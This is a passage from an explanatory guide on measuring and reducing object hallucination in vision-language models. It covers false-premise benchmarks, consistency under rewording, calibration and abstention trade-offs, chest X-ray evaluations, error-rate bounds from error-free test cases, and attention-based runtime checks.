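- **Coverage beside every hallucination rate.** If coverage fell, add the rate of the original model stopped at the same coverage. Count each type of object once per caption as well as every mention, and repeat the comparison on a second set of images. CHAIR-DPO's stopping share was 77% on one set and 61% on the other.
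- **The yes ratio beside POPE accuracy.** Shift the original model's threshold until it says yes equally often. Only a difference in accuracy that survives this shift is evidence of better recognition.
- **A general-ability test that the original model does well on.** A score near guessing cannot show damage. The test should include questions about fine detail and reasoning, because a model can lose these while its descriptions of everyday objects improve.
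- **A swapped-image test.** Measure how strongly the model prefers words for real objects over words for invented ones, first with the right image and then with a different one. The preference should shrink sharply. Include similar images among the replacements.

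## Deciding whether the model is reliable enough for a given use

A model can learn to invent far fewer objects in its descriptions and still be easy to mislead. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after SENTINEL training. Training cut the share of captions with an invented object from 53% to 9%. But when a question assumed that an absent object was in the picture, the trained model corrected the mistake only 5% of the time, compared with 6% before.

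A reliable model also has to give the same answer when the user rewords the question, reject false premises, and be more confident when it is more likely to be right. It should decline when the image doesn't show the answer, and do all this on new kinds of images. How much each property matters depends on the use.

### The same question in other words

The test is to ask each question in several ways that mean the same thing and count how many answers change. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of left and right. The benchmark, TableTest, includes 4,032 computer-generated pictures of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. The models could name at least 96% of the objects when each appeared alone. The last column shows results when a written description replaced the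 picture.

| Task | Idefics2, picture (%) | Llama 3.2, picture (%) | Llama 3.2, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether A is to the left or right of B | 85 | 98 | 98 |
| Judge "A is to the left of B" true or false | 95 | 86 | 99 |
| Pick a true statement from four | 84 | 86 | 93 |
| Pick a false statement from four | 43 | 44 | 85 |
| Fill in "The __ is on the left side of the table" | 89 | 88 | 98 |
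| Fill in "The __ is to the left of the __" | 39 | 26 | 96 |

Llama 3.2 got between 26% and 98% right on the same pictures, depending on the task. It did much better on the last task with text, so it evidently understood the task. But the tasks differ in difficulty, and picking a false statement takes more than knowing which object is on the left. On the true-or-false task, which allows a closer comparison, the three models in the study correctly judged 88% of true statements but only 66% of false ones. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. A team can easily run the same test on its own questions, though.

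Average accuracy can hide how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a question. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording the questions made no measurable difference to the accuracy of four systems that read pathology slides, yet it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. This happens when about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Stable answers are not enough either, because a model can be consistent by ignoring the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, asked medical models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several wordings, then asked again without the X-ray. On one dataset, rewording changed only 1.5% of LLaVA-Rad's answers, and the other 98.5% stayed the same without the X-ray. The model still scored 83%, because the right answer was yes 81% of the time.

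Some of these yes-or-no answers may match by coincidence, as in the study by Ben-Levi and colleagues. Sadanandan and Behzadan also argue that training a model to be consistent makes it rely less on the image, but their evidence is mixed. On a balanced set of questions, the share of stable answers that didn't need the image rose from 45% to 82% for MedGemma after such training, but fell from 94% to 72% for LLaVA-Rad. Each test had fewer than 100 questions.

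### Questions with a false premise

HalluScope, the benchmark that Khayatan and colleagues built, has four questions for each photograph. One photograph shows a baseball game with a bat but no cap:

- "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" (present)
- "Is a statue present in the image?" (absent and unrelated)
- "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" (absent but plausible)
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" (false premise)

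On one set of these photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B was right about 98% of the unrelated objects and 87% of the plausible ones, but it rejected only 59% of the false premises. So for at least 27% of the photographs, it correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly, but accepted a question that assumed the object was there.

The same team's training method, HalluVL-DPO, uses 20,000 preference examples. The model itself generates many of the answers, from prompts with correct or misleading hints added. A pair counts up to three times as much in training when the chosen answer says the object is absent and the rejected one treats it as present. The table shows results before and after training. The last column comes from CP-Bench, a separate benchmark that also has questions with true premises.

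| Model | False premises rejected (%) | Present objects recognised (%) | True premises accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.9 → 84.7 | 94.9 → 84.3 | 100 → 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.0 → 82.8 | 93.3 → 92.0 | 88.0 → 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 → 75.3 | 94.1 → 93.9 | 81.8 → 75.9 |

The models improved, but they also rejected too many true premises after training. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 12% to 30%. Khayatan and colleagues argue that stronger models lose little, which is true of the simple recognition questions but not of these questions about premises.

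CP-Bench shows that both models got better at telling true premises from false ones, not just more suspicious. A model that accepted every premise, or rejected every one, would average 50% across the benchmark's true and false premises. LLaVA's average rose from 50% to 73%, and Qwen2-VL's from 54% to 72%. HalluScope alone could not have shown this improvement, because it has no true-premise questions about attributes, and a model that denied every object would score 100% on its false premises. A team's own test should therefore include both true and false premises.

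### Fewer errors or fewer answers

The usual test of a model's confidence is calibration. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that calibration is not enough for deciding which answers to trust. A model that is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong. Telling right answers from wrong ones requires discrimination, meaning that the model gives right answers higher confidence.

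Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions about images and gets 75 right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |

If the model declines the 20 questions in the bottom row, its error rate falls from 25% to 17.5% (14 of the remaining 80), and it loses 9 correct answers. To reach 5%, it has to decline the middle row too, which leaves only 38 of its 75 correct answers, a loss of 49%.

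With better discrimination, a model would lose far fewer right answers by declining. Another model might also be perfectly calibrated and get 75 right, but be 96% confident in 75 answers (72 right) and 12% confident in the other 25 (3 right). Declining the second group would reduce its error rate to 4% and lose only three right answers.

The best confidence cut-off depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining to answer does neither, the model should answer only when its confidence is above k/(1 + k). This cut-off is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9.

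Yona and colleagues ran a simulation with a realistic spread of confidence, in which a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. When that 71% figure was raised to 85%, near the top of the published results they reviewed, the same reduction in errors still meant discarding about 28% of the right answers. They conclude that many reported reductions in hallucination come from answering less often, and they recommend plotting the error rate against the share of right answers kept.

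The evidence for a trade-off between errors and refusals comes from factual questions in text, so it applies to images only by analogy. Models still have much room for basic improvement on images, where better perception could reduce errors without more refusals. But preference training can produce the same trade-off, as when it changed how readily LLaVA answered yes on POPE without improving its ability to recognise objects.

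They propose that the model should give a confidence level with each answer. In the first example, it would give all 100 answers and mark the 20 with the lowest confidence as guesses. This helps a person who can check the doubtful answers, but not a program that copies an invoice total straight into the accounts, unless the program can act on the warning.

### Reading chest X-rays

Medical images are a demanding use, and researchers have tested models on them in more ways than on most other images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A model that read the images perfectly would change its answer when the correct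 answer changed and keep it otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Changed when the answer reversed (%) | Changed when it stayed the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 53.5 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. The three best models used the X-rays, but they still gave about half of their originally right answers after those answers had become wrong. They were also no more confident when a right answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. A model that received no images beat two that did. It did not beat the radiologists,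 although a text-only model had outscored radiologists on ReXVQA.

The researchers also tested whether the models would decline when there was no evidence. With no image, Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present. When they replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, it declined 86% of these questions, usually pointing out that there was no chest. With random noise, it declined only 45%. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma mostly answered even with no image.

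### Preference training on X-ray reports

Writing a full report is harder than answering yes or no. Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, trained report-writing models with ordinary DPO. The method needs no new labels, because the chosen answer for each X-ray is the radiologist's report and the rejected one is a random report on another X-ray. As in IC-VCO, the model cannot identify the chosen answer from wording alone, because each report is rejected about as often as it is chosen.

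A radiologist with 15 years of experience reviewed 100 cases, comparing one model's reports from before and after training. The radiologist preferred the trained model's report in 33 cases and the original's in 7, and rated the other 60 as ties. That lead is too large to put down to chance. But it reflects one person's judgement, and the paper does not say whether the radiologist knew which model had written each report. A preference also doesn't show that either report was safe to use. In one of the paper's examples of improvement, the trained model's report describes both a large and a "small to moderate" collection of fluid around the same lung.

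The gains did not always carry over to new data. All five models improved on an automatic quality score on two large datasets, but three got slightly worse on a third, IU X-Ray. Samokhin and colleagues attribute the drop to its different reporting style. If they are right, the models may read its X-rays as well as before and only word the findings differently. To tell whether accuracy or only wording changed, a team should have people check the findings on images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

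*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) also supports the argument that imitation needs preference training alongside it. Fine-tuning on radiologists' reports made models worse at detecting three selected findings, apparently because the reports leave some findings out. DPO improved detection.

A model can be more reliable than earlier ones and still be far from reliable enough to use. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), clinicians annotated 22 generated reports in an exploratory check. They found wrong or unsupported content in 13, a missed major finding in 15, and at least one major problem in 21. According to the paper, a blinded study with at least two radiologists must come before any clinical claims.

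When a model drafts reports for people to edit, the model and the person need to be tested together. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited the model's drafts produced reports with an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist still reviewed every report before use.

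### Does a medical model hallucinate less?

A model trained on medical data may not be the more reliable choice for medical use. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) found that seven general models gave a median of 76.6% hallucination-free answers, compared with 51.3% for four medical models. The tasks covered medical reasoning and looking up biomedical information, and physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events. The result is therefore weak evidence about images, where a model can make different kinds of mistakes, such as overlooking a shadow on an X-ray.

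The X-ray results above only partly fit this. Two general models beat both medical models that received images, but they were several times larger, and the largest general model did worst. A team should test both general and medical models on its own images before choosing.

### What 300 cases without an error can prove

An acceptance test needs a limit that the team sets in advance. Suppose a hospital will accept an error rate of at most 1%, and the model makes no errors in 300 independent cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

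p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the model makes no errors in 300 test cases, the team can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of error-free cases, so a limit of 0.1% would need about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error in 300 cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The test is strict because even a model with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at least one error in 300 cases 26% of the time. A team that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample and decide how many errors to allow.

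The bound can also mean less than it seems to:

- Ten questions about each of 30 X-rays are not 300 independent cases, because a model that misreads an X-ray may get several of its questions wrong.
- If only 30 of the 300 patients have pneumonia, a perfect score shows only that the model misses less than about 10% of pneumonia cases. Missed findings and false alarms need separate tests.
- If the model declines 100 cases and gets the other 200 right, the bound on its answers is 1.5%.
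- If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect model will seem to make about six errors.
- If the team fixes the model after a failure and tests it again on the same cases, the calculation no longer holds.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. A new scanner, a different group of patients or a reworded prompt requires a new test.

### Checks while the model is running

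Some methods try to detect errors as the model makes them. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Los Alamos National Laboratory called the Prelim Attention Score. When the model writes the name of an object, it divides its attention among the image, the instructions, a start marker and the words it has already written. The score is the share that goes to those earlier words, averaged over the parallel attention units ("heads") in the network's first layer. A high score suggests that the model is continuing its own text rather than describing the picture.

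If the score is 0.25 for "vase" and 0.45 for "forks", a system with a cut-off of 0.4 would flag "forks". The check adds almost no computation because the model already computes these attention weights.

Across three 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of everyday photographs, an invented object scored higher than a real one 85% of the time on average. Flagging objects by score would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a model mentions 100 objects, of which 15 are invented, and the scores of real and invented objects follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 12 of the 15 would also flag about 23 of the 85 real objects, so only about a third of the flags would be right.

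Some of the score's success may also come from word position. Invented objects tend to appear late in a description, when the model has more earlier words to attend to. Comparing the score with position alone would show how much measuring attention adds.

The score can't reveal an object that the model failed to mention. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested it only on whether objects exist, not on colours, positions or answers to questions. The score may also miss an error such as a television that the model invents because the image shows a remote control, since the model's attention may then be on the image. Computing the score requires access to the model's internals, which companies often do not provide. Clark (2026) reports in *Seeing Or Guessing?* that the laboratory suggests the score could eventually support medical imaging, but the published tests used no medical images.

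Other checks need only the model's answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend running each question again without the image and treating an unchanged answer with suspicion. This takes one extra run per question, but it will flag some answers that match by coincidence and miss those where the model used the wrong part of the image. Rephrasing the question catches answers that change with the wording, but not mistakes that stay the same. Flagging only low-confidence answers can select the wrong ones. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests on one X-ray dataset, the models were on average more confident in stable answers that didn't need the image than in unstable answers that did.

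A team that plans to rely on any of these checks should run its acceptance test on the model and the check together, counting the errors that get through and the correct answers the check holds back.
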